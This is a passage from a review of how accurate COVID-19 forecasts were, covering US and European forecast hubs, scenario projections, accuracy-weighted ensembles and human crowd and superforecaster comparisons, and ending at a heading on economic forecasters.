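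A "no change" forecast is easy to beat when deaths have been rising for a month. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, used a harder benchmark. They evaluated the eight teams that had sent forecasts of total US deaths to the CDC every week from 20 June 2020 to 20 March 2021. For comparison, they fitted a quadratic curve to the last five weekly totals and extended it, which amounts to assuming that weekly deaths will keep rising or falling by the same number each week.

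Suppose weekly deaths have been 5,000, 5,500, 6,000 and 6,500. The curve continues with 7,000, 7,500, 8,000 and 8,500. If deaths instead peak at 7,000 and then fall by 500 a week, the curve is exactly right in the first week, but its cumulative total is too high by 1,000 after two weeks, 3,000 after three and 6,000 after four. Extrapolating like this is hard to beat over one week but can be far off over a month.

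The results followed that pattern. Errors rose sharply in November 2020, so Coroneo and colleagues split the period into two halves of 20 weeks. These are the average errors in total US deaths:

| Period and horizon | Curve | Ensemble | Best single team |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2020, one week | 654 | 945 | 1,034 (Northeastern) |
| June–October 2020, four weeks | 6,541 | 1,899 | 2,512 (Georgia Tech) |
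| November 2020–March 2021, one week | 2,415 | 4,943 | 4,260 (Los Alamos) |
| November 2020–March 2021, four weeks | 15,132 | 9,422 | 7,797 (Northeastern) |

No team beat the curve one week ahead in either half, and the curve was often better by more than chance would explain. Three and four weeks ahead, several teams and the ensemble clearly beat the curve in the first half. The ensemble still had smaller errors than the curve in the second half, but the difference could have been luck. Twenty overlapping forecasts are too few to detect any but a large advantage, so the second half is weak evidence that the models had stopped being useful.

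Even so, the models' advantage over the curve shrank just as deaths surged. Four weeks ahead, the ensemble's error rose from 29% of the curve's to 62%. On average, every team's forecasts were too low. The winter surge itself is a more likely cause than the more contagious variant that Coroneo and colleagues suggest may have contributed. CDC researchers expected that variant to become dominant only by March 2021, so it can't explain much of the change in November.

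### Forecasts of cases

Case forecasts were much worse than death forecasts, though they would have been more useful because cases rise first. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored 9.7 million case forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021 for counties, states and the whole country. Only seven of 22 models beat a baseline that predicted no change at state level, and 11 did at national level.

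The researchers used the estimated reproduction number to label each week in each state as rising, peak, falling or low. Most models did worst while cases were rising and second worst while cases were falling. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes. In November 2020, the ensemble's ranges contained fewer than half even one week ahead.

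Lopez and colleagues also checked whether models predicted the direction of cases correctly. They counted a forecast as "increasing" if it gave at least a 75% chance that cases would be above their latest level. Models made such forecasts most often at peaks, when growth was about to end. Only a minority of forecasts made during rises met that threshold, and when models did predict a rise, they often underestimated its size.

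The baseline, which always predicts a flat line, beat most teams even when cases were rising or falling. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider ranges. The other models' forecasts contained more information about the trend, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than that information helped. Teams could have improved their scores somewhat by widening their ranges, without getting any better at predicting waves.

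By most measures, the best case model was LNQ-ens1, a combination of three machine-learning models whose weights its team adjusted by hand every week. It was the only model whose 95% ranges contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. The researchers adjusted its accuracy score for missing weeks, but this can't show how well it would have forecast those waves.

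The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, after reported cases had fallen outside the published ranges in repeated surges. In the last set it posted, just before the Omicron wave, the 95% ranges did not contain the reported number in most places at every forecast horizon.

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reaches an equally negative conclusion using a different measure, average percentage error. About two-thirds of the case models failed to beat a no-change rule, and about a third failed to beat a straight-line trend. Ensembles had no advantage by this measure, whereas Lopez and colleagues found that the Hub's ensemble beat the baseline in every phase. The choice of score may explain part of the disagreement. Average percentage error penalizes forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most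 100%.

Models in other countries made similar mistakes. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes forecasts that undershot the start of waves and overshot their peaks, although the peaks mostly fell within the stated ranges. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports that the model ensemble and crowds of human forecasters overshot the July 2021 peak in cases.

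Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because people who died of COVID-19 usually did so weeks after testing positive. If the delay is three weeks, many of the deaths in a three-week forecast will be among people already in the case count, and the forecaster mainly has to estimate what share of them will die. Nearly all the death models that Cramer and colleagues scored used case data. Case models had no equally good early signal, and home testing and new definitions changed what counted as a case. The death forecasts did better partly because their task was easier, so their record is weak evidence that their makers could foresee a new wave.

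### The charge that forecasting failed

In June 2020, two months after the Hub started, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that governments had locked down whole populations because of predictions that turned out to be wildly wrong. New York officials had warned that the state could need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 people in hospital with the virus. A Massachusetts General Hospital model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died.

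Ioannidis and colleagues called the Hub very useful for collecting forecasts but found the forecasts confusingly varied. On 3 June 2020, eight of the Hub's models forecast US deaths in a week about three weeks ahead. Their middle estimates ran from 2,419 to 11,190, and their 95% ranges together extended from fewer than 100 to more than 16,000. Ioannidis and colleagues blamed poor early data, the assumption that everyone mixes equally with everyone else, and the sensitivity of exponential growth to small errors. They also suspected groupthink among modellers and thought extreme forecasts were more likely to reach the public.

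That last suspicion also applies to their own evidence, since they took many of their examples from press reports of influential forecasts. *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, objects that they treated one much-publicised and flawed model, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, as typical of the field. It also points out that on 9 April Ioannidis had estimated fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season. More than 330,000 Americans had died by the end of the year. In a later version of their article, the three concede that one of them had made a failed forecast.

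The blog post also faults the columnist John Fund, who accused Neil Ferguson of bad forecasts in past health crises by comparing the death tolls with the top of Ferguson's ranges. The top of a range should usually be higher than the outcome. Ioannidis and colleagues give two older examples, only one of which is a clear miss. Modellers predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 British deaths from swine flu in 2009, and 457 people died. For the human form of mad cow disease, a forecast ran from 50 to 150,000 British deaths, and the toll was close to the lower figure, so the range was hardly wrong but was too wide to be much use.

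The later record supports part of the criticism, as the models were overconfident and least reliable when the trend turned. But Ioannidis and colleagues described forecasts that were too high, whereas the Hub's forecasts of deaths were more often too low, particularly in the winter after the article appeared.

### Forecasts and scenarios

Modellers also argued in their defence that many of the alarming numbers were never forecasts. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, responding to a similar criticism by the Harvard professor Vikram Patel, says that the highest death tolls described what would happen if nobody intervened. It adds that a dire prediction can change people's behaviour and so prevent the predicted outcome. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, a guide for American health departments, also urges them to distinguish forecasts from scenarios, which only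 describe what would happen under given assumptions.

The defence that lockdowns changed the outcome works well for the gap between the Imperial College team's projection of 510,000 deaths and Britain's actual toll. It works less well for Georgia, because the hospital's model assumed that the state would reopen and it did, though residents may have been more cautious than the model assumed. Ioannidis and colleagues anticipated this defence and objected that modellers never have to admit a mistake if they can always credit lockdowns for the gap between prediction and outcome.

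Testing the defence requires scoring only the projections whose assumptions came true. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues did this for a second American hub in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023). The hub began work in December 2020. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks, usually under four scenarios that combined, for example, high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less contagious variant. The hub released 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022 and withheld another because Omicron had already made it obsolete.

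For 14 of the 19 assumptions that the researchers could check, the truth lay between the scenario designers' high and low values. New variants were the main problem. In seven of the 14 rounds, an unanticipated variant became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

Howerton and colleagues then discarded the weeks after such a takeover and kept the scenarios closest to what happened, which left 31% of the total. On these, the hub's ensemble beat a no-change baseline by 46% for cases, 39% for hospital admissions and 58% for deaths. Its 95% ranges contained about 79% of outcomes, while a typical individual model's contained roughly 41%. The ensemble did worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which used much newer data.

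The modellers' defence is partly right. Dropping the weeks with an unexpected variant left scores the same or better in 64 of 84 comparisons, though some of that gain came from no longer scoring the most distant weeks. But the scenarios closest to reality gave the best projections in only 24 of 42 cases. In the others, the models did at least as well with assumptions that had turned out wrong, or in weeks after their assumptions had failed. Even with roughly correct assumptions, the ensemble projected only 24% of the rises in cases, admissions and deaths, and projected a fall in another 23%. These results overstate how useful the projections were at the time, because the researchers picked the closest scenarios afterwards, while a health official reading a new round had four projections and no way to know which one to use.

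The Delta and Omicron waves show most clearly what the models needed to be accurate. The projections made before Delta were the worst of any period. They included assumptions that matched how contagious the variant was, but they still missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that the scenarios missed other changes, with vaccine protection fading faster than expected and people becoming less cautious when cases were low in early summer.

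The projections for Omicron captured the weekly course of the wave well for three months, and for cases and hospital admissions they were more accurate than even the four-week forecasts. By then, data from South Africa had shown how the variant behaved, and Americans' behaviour was fairly stable. The short-term case forecasts that the CDC posted in December 2021 failed at the start of the same wave. The models could therefore sometimes perform well despite a large change, provided that someone had measured its effects elsewhere and the modellers used those measurements.

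## Did a model's past accuracy show which models to trust next?

Forecast Hub followers could see each week which models had been most accurate so far. If past accuracy predicted accuracy over the next few weeks, a combined forecast that gave the best models more weight should have beaten the median, which treats all models alike. This is the most direct test of track records in the COVID-19 data, because the same models answered the same kind of question week after week.

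### How weighting works

A simple method weights each model by 1 divided by its average past error, so a model with half the error gets twice the weight. Researchers then order the forecasts from lowest to highest and add up the weights until they reach half the total. The forecast at that point, called the weighted median, is the combined forecast.

Suppose cases have been rising for months and reached 5,000 last week. A trend model extends the rise, a flat model repeats last week's number, and a cautious model always predicts a fall.

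| | Trend model | Flat model | Cautious model | Plain median | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, last 12 weeks | 100 | 400 | 800 | | |
| Weight | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | | |
| Forecast for next week | 6,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Error if cases rise to 5,900 | 100 | 900 | 1,900 | 900 | 100 |
| Error if cases fall to 4,200 | 1,800 | 800 | 200 | 800 | 1,800 |

If the rise continues, weighting makes the combined forecast 800 cases more accurate. If cases fall, the ranking of the three models reverses and weighting makes the forecast 1,000 cases less accurate.

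The damage can last more than a week. One bad week raises the trend model's 12-week average error only to about 240, so it keeps 53% of the weight and its forecast is still the weighted median. Suppose it estimates growth from the past month and now forecasts 4,600, while the flat model forecasts 4,200 and the cautious model 3,400. If cases fall to 3,500, the weighted median is off by 1,100 and the plain median by 700. Weights based on a three-week window would already be almost equal, but luck affects such a short record more. In this example, weighting adds 1,400 cases of error over the two weeks of the turn and removes 800 in each week of continued growth, so it reduces total error only if the old ranking lasts at least two more weeks.

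Real models also differed in this way. *Real-time COVID-19 hospital admissions forecasting with leading indicators and ensemble methods* (2023) reports that in England, a model that extrapolated the growth rate did well while the epidemic was growing or shrinking but failed at turning points. Models that used early signals followed the epidemic less closely overall but could anticipate short-term turns.

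### Cases and deaths in the United States

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested weighting on the Hub's own forecasts. They call an ensemble "trained" if it uses the models' past scores and "untrained" if it treats them equally. Their main trained ensemble took the ten models with the best scores over the last 12 weeks and gave each a weight proportional to

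exp(−θ × relative score)

A model's relative score is its weighted interval score compared with the no-change baseline's. When θ is 0, all ten models count equally. When θ is 5, a model with a relative score of 0.6 gets about seven times the weight of a model that matches the baseline. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks.

The researchers developed the weighting method on forecasts from July 2020 to April 2021, when it beat the plain median for both cases and deaths. They then tested it, unchanged, on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022, a period that included the Delta and Omicron waves. Weighting still helped with deaths. For cases, however, it lost its earlier advantage, and the weighted median's average score was about 2,400 worse than the plain median's, in units of weekly cases per state.

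For deaths, a few models were consistently good, notably UMass-MechBayes, from the University of Massachusetts, and Karlen-pypm, from a physicist at the University of Victoria in Canada. The trained ensemble gave them more weight and beat the plain median nearly every week. Cramer and colleagues also found some stability when they split the pandemic into four phases. Only UMass-MechBayes and the Hub's ensemble were among the three best models in three of the phases. In November 2021 the Hub adopted the weighted median for its official death forecasts.

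Weighting models by past accuracy worked well for case forecasts while the ensemble included LNQ-ens1, the best case model. When that team stopped submitting in June 2021, most of the weight moved to Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave faded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. In January 2022, the same thing happened with JHUAPL-Bucky, a model from Johns Hopkins University that captured the start of the Omicron wave and then overshot its peak. Both times, the trained ensemble increased the model's weight just as its forecasts began to fail.

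Karlen-pypm was reliable on deaths and erratic on cases in the same months. A model's record on one quantity is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another, even a closely related one. Ray and colleagues think recent cases gave the death models an early signal that the trend in deaths would change, whereas the best case models often just extrapolated recent trends.

The researchers also examined 159 peaks in weekly cases across the states. In forecasts made the week before a peak, weighting improved accuracy for the peak week but made the errors for the following weeks much larger. Weighting did not cause this problem at the 146 peaks in deaths.

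To see how stable the ranking was, Ray and colleagues calculated the weights that would have been best for each week in hindsight. One week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's. The best weights gave Karlen-pypm a large share at the start of the Delta wave and removed it near the peak, which nobody could have learned from a 12-week record.

The plain median also has a weakness at the start of new waves. At most two models accurately forecast the growth in cases at those times, and two models out of dozens have little effect on a median. In January 2022 the Hub introduced a compromise, capping any one model's weight in its trained ensembles at 0.3. Because the cap is below half, no model can determine the weighted median alone. The cap greatly improved scores on past case forecasts, mostly in short periods near peaks, but the researchers chose it after seeing the failures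 it was meant to prevent.

### Weighting every model or picking the best one

Someone who trusts track records completely would simply use the model with the best record. Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, tested this on the Hub's death forecasts over 74 weeks ending in January 2022. For each state and week, their "previous best" method used the model with the best past score in that state. They compared it with the simple average of all the models, with the median, and with an average that weighted each model by 1 divided by its past score. These are the results for weekly deaths:

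| Method | Whole period | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 7% better | 8% better | 2% better |
| Weighted average | 4% better | 4% better | 3% better |
| Previous best model | 20% worse | 13% worse | 30% worse |

All figures compare a method's weighted interval score with the simple average's. Picking the previous best model did worse in the second half, even though the records were longer by then. Longer records help only if the models' relative skill stays the same, and teams were changing their models and joining or leaving the Hub.

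Past scores were still useful. A typical single model scored about 90% worse than the simple average, so choosing by past score was much better than choosing at random. The comparison is rough because Taylor and Taylor scored each single model only on the weeks for which it had forecasts. Even so, past scores seem to have been good for identifying bad models but poor for identifying the one that would be best next.

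For the widest ranges (95%), the weighted average was 12% better than the simple average, compared with 8% for the median. Someone planning for a bad case might therefore prefer weighting, even though the median had the better overall score.

### Why the studies disagree

Earlier results were more favorable to weighting. *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models* covers American forecasts from 2020 and reports that a score-weighted ensemble generally beat an unweighted one, with smaller differences for cases than for deaths. The weighted ensemble also lost less accuracy when the epidemic changed in December 2020. Taylor and Taylor had found weighting to be the most accurate method in an earlier study of cumulative deaths up to January 2021. When they extended the period by a year and used a somewhat different set of models, the median was the most accurate, beating the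 simple average by 43%, compared with 23% for the weighted average.

That reversal happened mainly because wild forecasts were more common in the later data, and they distort any average, weighted or not, far more than a median. European results were similar. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) compared four ensembles for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. For deaths one week ahead, where a no-change forecast scores 1 and lower is better, the simple average scored 1.81 and the weighted average 0.65. The plain median scored 0.61, and weighting it made no difference. Much of the value of past scores was probably in identifying models that made wild errors, which the median already protects against.

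Weighting the median by models' past accuracy made forecasts worse at longer horizons. Four weeks ahead, the weighted median scored 0.86 for cases and the plain median 0.78, where lower is better. For deaths, the scores were 0.67 and 0.62. A four-week forecast is more likely than a shorter one to include a turning point, when the old ranking of models stops being useful.

Gaps in the data can also make it harder to weight models by past accuracy. When Ray and colleagues applied their American method unchanged to Europe, it did worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths. About half the European models covered only a few countries, so for many countries only a few of the ten selected models had forecasts. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the hub there based each model's weight on only six recent forecasts. That was practical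 with so little history, but Sherratt and colleagues note that the study did not confirm the advantage weighting had shown in America.

The length of the training window seems to matter less than the forecast target and the period. Ray and colleagues tried windows of 4, 8 and 12 weeks as well as the whole history, and found only a slight sign that 8 to 12 weeks was best. Short windows are noisy, while long ones adapt slowly. Lopez and colleagues found that the Hub's trained ensemble did not beat its plain median for cases. They report that the team behind the most successful case model, LNQ-ens1, based its weekly weights on the previous week's performance, but they could not tell whether the model's success came from the weights, the data or the component models.

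Together, these studies support a narrow use of track records. While conditions lasted, a model's recent accuracy on the same quantity helped show whether to trust its next forecasts, especially when a few models were consistently good. Recent accuracy became much less informative when the trend turned, and for forecasts of case counts, relying on it could then be worse than ignoring track records.

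### Weighting by calibration

Colonna and colleagues compared combined forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead, using 22 models in 49 states during 2021. They took their weights from Cooke's classical model, which one of them, Roger Cooke, developed for combining the judgements of human experts.

The method first checks calibration. Each forecast gives five values, which the outcome should fall below 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of the time. These values divide the possible outcomes into six intervals, and the method counts how often the outcome lands in each. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch between the actual and expected counts at least as large as the one observed, if the stated probabilities were right. A model with far too many outcomes outside its ranges scores close to zero. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are and drops any model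 whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The calibration score varies far more than the narrowness measure, so an overconfident model can't make up for poor calibration with narrow ranges.

The models ranked differently on accuracy and calibration. Of the four models with the most accurate central forecasts, only one was among the seven best once the researchers considered the forecasts' stated ranges.

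The weighted ensemble was better calibrated than the official median ensemble. A test at the 5% level rejected the median ensemble's calibration in 12 of the 49 states and the weighted ensemble's in none. But the median ensemble had narrower ranges and a higher combined score, 0.32 against 0.21. An equally weighted average of the models' full probability distributions scored only 0.01.

However, the formula gives each model a single weight per state for the whole year, calculated from the same weeks the researchers used to score the ensemble. A forecast for March could therefore benefit from weights that reflected outcomes in October. The results don't show whether a model's calibration early in 2021 predicted its calibration later, which is what someone using a track record needs to know. Ray and colleagues avoided this problem by using only data available at the time of each forecast.

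### Did flu forecasters' records carry over?

Ray and colleagues suggest letting an ensemble's weights depend on whether cases are rising or falling, so that it could learn which models do well in each phase. That requires records from several waves, which nobody has in the first year of a new disease. Flu forecasters had them from past winters, and *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles* (2017) describes flu ensembles whose weights varied with conditions and generally followed changes in which model was most accurate.

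Forecasting teams had flu records from before the pandemic through FluSight, the CDC's forecasting challenge. If skill at forecasting epidemics carries over from one disease to another, the leading FluSight teams should have led the COVID-19 rankings too. No published analysis seems to compare the two sets of results.

Five institutions whose flu research Ray and colleagues cite also had models among the 28 that Cramer and colleagues scored on COVID-19 deaths, which allows a rough check of whether experience with flu predicted accuracy on COVID-19. The University of Massachusetts ranked 2nd, Carnegie Mellon 11th, Los Alamos National Laboratory 14th, Columbia 15th and the company Predictive Science 27th. Their average rank was about 14, which is what five models picked at random would get. Two models from outside this group, Karlen-pypm and one from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, ranked 3rd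 and 4th. Five institutions are too few to rule out a moderate link, and publishing flu research doesn't show that a team did well in FluSight. A proper test would compare each team's FluSight scores with its COVID-19 scores from the first months of the Hub, before the teams had a COVID-19 record to learn from.

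## Did crowds of human forecasters do better than models?

A person who hears that the government is about to close restaurants can lower next month's case forecast the same day, while most models adjust only once the closures show up in their data. People might therefore do better than models when the trend turns, which is when the forecast hubs did worst. A few research teams tested this by scoring people and models on the same COVID-19 questions.

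### Germany and Poland, winter 2020–21

In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers to forecast weekly cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. Volunteers started from last week's number in a web application, then adjusted the middle estimate and the width of the range. For 21 weeks from 12 October 2020, the researchers averaged the answers into one crowd forecast and compared it with the median of about five other models at the German and Polish Forecast Hub.

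Bosse's thesis gives the results for all four horizons. Each value in this table is the crowd's weighted interval score divided by the model ensemble's, so a ratio below 1 means the crowd did better.

| Horizon | Crowd's score, cases | Crowd's score, deaths | Case outcomes inside crowd's 90% ranges | Case outcomes inside ensemble's 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.80 | 1.07 | 79% | 81% |
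| Two weeks | 0.89 | 1.26 | 55% | 64% |
| Three weeks | 0.81 | 1.30 | 48% | 62% |
| Four weeks | 0.70 | 1.17 | 38% | 52% |

At every horizon, the crowd beat the models on cases but lost to them on deaths. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people are good at sensing trends that are hard to model, but have little intuition for how many of today's cases will become deaths and when, which a model can calculate from past data.

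The crowd was also badly overconfident. Four weeks ahead, its 50% ranges contained only two of 42 case outcomes. It still did better because its middle estimates were closer, so wider ranges would probably have increased its lead.

In November 2020, German cases stopped rising and began to fall. No forecast predicted the turn, and all of them overshot, although the volunteers in the crowd may have known about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing rules from 11 November. The crowd then adjusted fastest and the model ensemble slowest. The crowd was also the quickest to adjust in Poland that month. When German cases rose again in December, every forecast was too low.

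Only 32 people took part, and a typical forecast combined predictions from six of them. Most people forecast only once. The only two who forecast every week were researchers who ran the study, and they supplied more than a quarter of the weekly submissions. The researchers recruited mostly among friends and colleagues at an epidemic modelling centre in London, and 17 of the 32 participants called themselves experts, so the result is closer to a test of modellers without their models than of the general public. The researchers also did not choose participants for their past accuracy. Scores varied so much from week to week that the 11% lead at two weeks could be luck.

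### The United Kingdom, summer 2021

Many of the same researchers repeated the exercise from 24 May to 16 August 2021, this time as a public tournament with small cash prizes. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports that 90 people took part, with a median of 17 each week. Most again forecast only once. Four of the authors made 118 of the 535 forecasts.

Participants could forecast cases and deaths directly, or they could forecast the reproduction number, which a computer model converted into cases and then deaths. The second method was meant to let people judge how behaviour and policy would change the spread, while the model did the arithmetic, such as accounting for reporting delays.

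The researchers scored every forecast on both the natural and the logarithmic scale. On the natural scale, a forecast of 300,000 cases when 200,000 occur is off by 100,000, and a forecast of 50,000 when 100,000 occur is off by only 50,000. On the logarithmic scale the second forecast is worse, because it is wrong by a factor of 2 and the first by a factor of 1.5. These are the scores two weeks ahead, divided by those of the European Forecast Hub's ensemble:

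| Method | Cases, natural | Cases, logarithmic | Deaths, natural | Deaths, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct forecasts | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Through the reproduction number | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Both combined | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

For cases, the ensemble scored better than all three sets of human forecasts on the natural scale and worse than all three on the logarithmic scale. It tended to forecast lower numbers, which hurt its scores less around the peak and more while cases were rising. Four weeks ahead, the ensemble did better on both scales.

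Forecasting cases through the reproduction number worked about as well as forecasting them directly, but the death forecasts made this way scored about twice as badly as the ensemble's. The computer model assumed that the share of cases ending in death would stay the same as in the previous four weeks, but vaccination, the Delta variant and a younger mix of patients were changing it. Participants could not adjust that share or see the death forecasts their answers produced.

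Reported cases peaked on 17 July, two days before the government lifted the last restrictions. People following the news had reason to expect cases to keep rising, which may partly explain why every group overshot. The forecasts made on 19 July for the end of the month were especially bad and dominate the average scores on the natural scale. Both the human forecasts and the ensemble stayed far too high for three weeks after the peak. News about policy had probably helped the volunteers in November 2020, but in July it suggested that cases would rise, and they fell.

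The comparison probably understates the difference between people and models, because the combined crowd forecast was one of about nine members of the Hub's ensemble. It also covers only 13 weekly forecasts and one peak. On deaths, the direct forecasts were slightly better than the ensemble, the reverse of the result in Germany and Poland. But UK deaths were almost flat for the first four weeks and then rose steadily, and a steady rise is relatively easy to predict.

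Self-described experts were only slightly more accurate on cases than non-experts, but they were better calibrated. Their 90% ranges for cases two weeks ahead contained 77% of outcomes, compared with 54% for non-experts. The two groups together did better than either alone.

### Metaculus and Good Judgment Open

Established forecasting platforms can recruit far more people. For *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (2022), Codi, Luk and colleagues collected forecasts for the United States in six monthly surveys from January to June 2021. They recruited 404 people, 71 from Metaculus and 333 from Good Judgment Open, and weighted their forecasts equally.

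The crowd's middle estimate for weekly deaths was off by 7% on average, and the American Forecast Hub's ensemble was off by 10%. For weekly cases, the crowd was off by 33.5% and the ensemble by 32.8%. The crowd came closer on four of the six death questions and three of the six case questions. With so few questions, this is roughly a tie. In Germany and Poland, by contrast, the crowd's advantage was on cases.

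*Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) analysed the same surveys using the weighted interval score. Individual people did slightly worse than individual models on average, but the combined crowd did about as well as the combined models. In all six surveys, the crowd's and the models' middle estimates for cases were wrong in the same direction, so people were not correcting the models' mistakes. Cases were mostly falling during these months, so the comparison does not show how well either group would have forecast the start of a wave.

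McAndrew and colleagues also tested whether to give more weight to people with better past scores. The average participant had skipped 71% of the forecasts, which made these track records a weak basis for weighting. When the researchers filled in the gaps with one method, weighting improved the crowd's forecasts of both cases and deaths, but with another method it made the death forecasts worse and barely changed the case forecasts.

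Staff of both platforms co-wrote these two papers, so the papers are not fully independent. However, their results can be checked against an outside standard, the Forecast Hub's model forecasts for the same questions. Both platforms were open to anyone, and the results don't show how well Good Judgment's professional superforecasters would have done.

### The superforecasters' reopening questions

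The best evidence on superforecasters after the first months comes from Good Judgment's own review of nine reopening questions. Their Brier scores averaged about 0.1 on the original scale from 0 to 2. On the questions about New York schools and the return of American football or baseball, they scored 0.007, which means they usually gave the correct answer more than a 90% chance. The score averages every day that a question was open, including the last days, when the answer may have been nearly certain. (The review gives two different scores for the Tokyo Olympics question, 0.086 and 0.109, but both are good.)

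The review compares the forecasts only with press commentary, such as analysts' predictions that Disney World would stay closed until 2021. Because it is easy to find commentators who turned out to be wrong, a fairer test would have compared the forecasts with a simple rule, such as "it will reopen on the next scheduled date", or with the public crowd on Good Judgment Open.

Good Judgment, which picked the nine questions, also sells the superforecasters' forecasts. The superforecasters answered more than 40 COVID-19 questions that closed between March 2020 and August 2021. The questions left out covered cases, deaths, government stimulus and vaccines, and the superforecasters' early vaccine forecasts had been poor. We can't tell from the nine questions whether the superforecasters did as well on the rest.

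The questions may also have suited the superforecasters. The first ones opened on 24 April 2020, when lockdowns were already in place, and the answers depended on money, politics and official decisions. One superforecaster argued that the International Olympic Committee would find a way to hold the Games because it earns almost three-quarters of its income from broadcast rights. Similar reasoning works on ordinary geopolitical questions, and the new virus had not much changed the motives of sports leagues and state governments.

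### Three people's predictions from April 2020

One small public test involved three individual forecasters, not a crowd. In April 2020 Scott Alexander published 20 predictions, most of them about the pandemic and due by the end of the year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional trader and sports gambler, answered the same questions after seeing Alexander's answers. Another reader, known as Bucky, answered them without seeing Alexander's.

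In *Mantic Monday*, Alexander scored his own forecasts along with Bucky's and Mowshowitz's, using a logarithmic rule that gives zero for always answering 50% and about 14 for a perfect set. Alexander and Bucky scored below zero. Mowshowitz scored barely above zero, and only after a last-minute change to the rules.

This scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A correct 90% forecast earns ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.59 points and a wrong one loses 1.61, so one miss cancels nearly three successes. All three were wrong on two questions, giving about a 90% chance that lockdowns would end by November and at least an 80% chance that the result of the American presidential election would be clear within a day.

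The person with the strongest betting record did best, as we would expect if track records predict accuracy. But he had the advantage of seeing another forecaster's answers, and 20 questions, many of them linked to the same epidemic, are far too few to rank three people. Alexander also had to decide some ambiguous outcomes himself. The test is mainly evidence of how easily thoughtful people became overconfident that spring.

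### Seeing a turn coming and adjusting to it

Forecasters can handle a sudden change well either by giving it a substantial probability before it appears in the data or by adjusting quickly afterward.

There is very little evidence that people with proven records could anticipate the pandemic's turns. The superforecasters gave only a 3% chance to the number of cases the world reached a month later. None of the crowds foresaw the November 2020 or July 2021 peaks either, though those crowds were not chosen for past accuracy. The models did better in one case, when the German and Polish ensemble followed or even anticipated the December peak in Polish deaths, which the crowd missed. Cases rise before deaths do, so the ensemble's success came partly from using existing data.

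The evidence for quick adjustment is better but mixed. The German and Polish crowd adjusted faster than the models in November 2020, but the British crowd's forecasts were still far too high three weeks after the July 2021 peak. McAndrew and Majumder (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, found that a crowd also adjusted over time. Individuals underestimated the outbreak's size, but the crowd's median estimate moved closer to the truth. The crowd beat three simple models at two to eight weeks ahead, although a no-change rule was better at one week. Its uncertainty did not shrink much as its estimates improved.

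Familiarity with the disease may also matter. Bosse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people beat models at forecasting two American flu seasons but did slightly worse than the models on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was new to the Americas.

The superforecasters' good reopening scores suggest that they could reason well about a crisis already under way. But they kept their 3% forecast for two weeks in February and March 2020 while the virus spread to more countries. This suggests that a proven record is some reason to expect sensible forecasts once a new situation is visible, but almost no reason to expect early warning of it. The evidence for sensible forecasts comes largely from nine questions that the company picked.

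The crowd studies can't fill that gap, because they scored the group's combined forecast and did not follow individuals through a turning point. A crowd of six can also change a lot when one or two people join or drop out, and those who stay may be the keenest or the most knowledgeable. The UK researchers published every individual forecast, so in principle someone could check whether the most accurate participants before the July peak were also the most accurate after it. But only five of the 90 participants took part in at least ten of the 13 weeks.

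## Did economic forecasters keep their rankings when conditions turned volatile?

The COVID-19 crowd studies had too few regular participants to follow individuals through a turning point. Surveys of professional economists have far more. Some have asked many of the same people the same questions every quarter for decades, so researchers can check whether the best forecasters in calm years were also the best in a crisis.

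### Twenty years of euro-area forecasts

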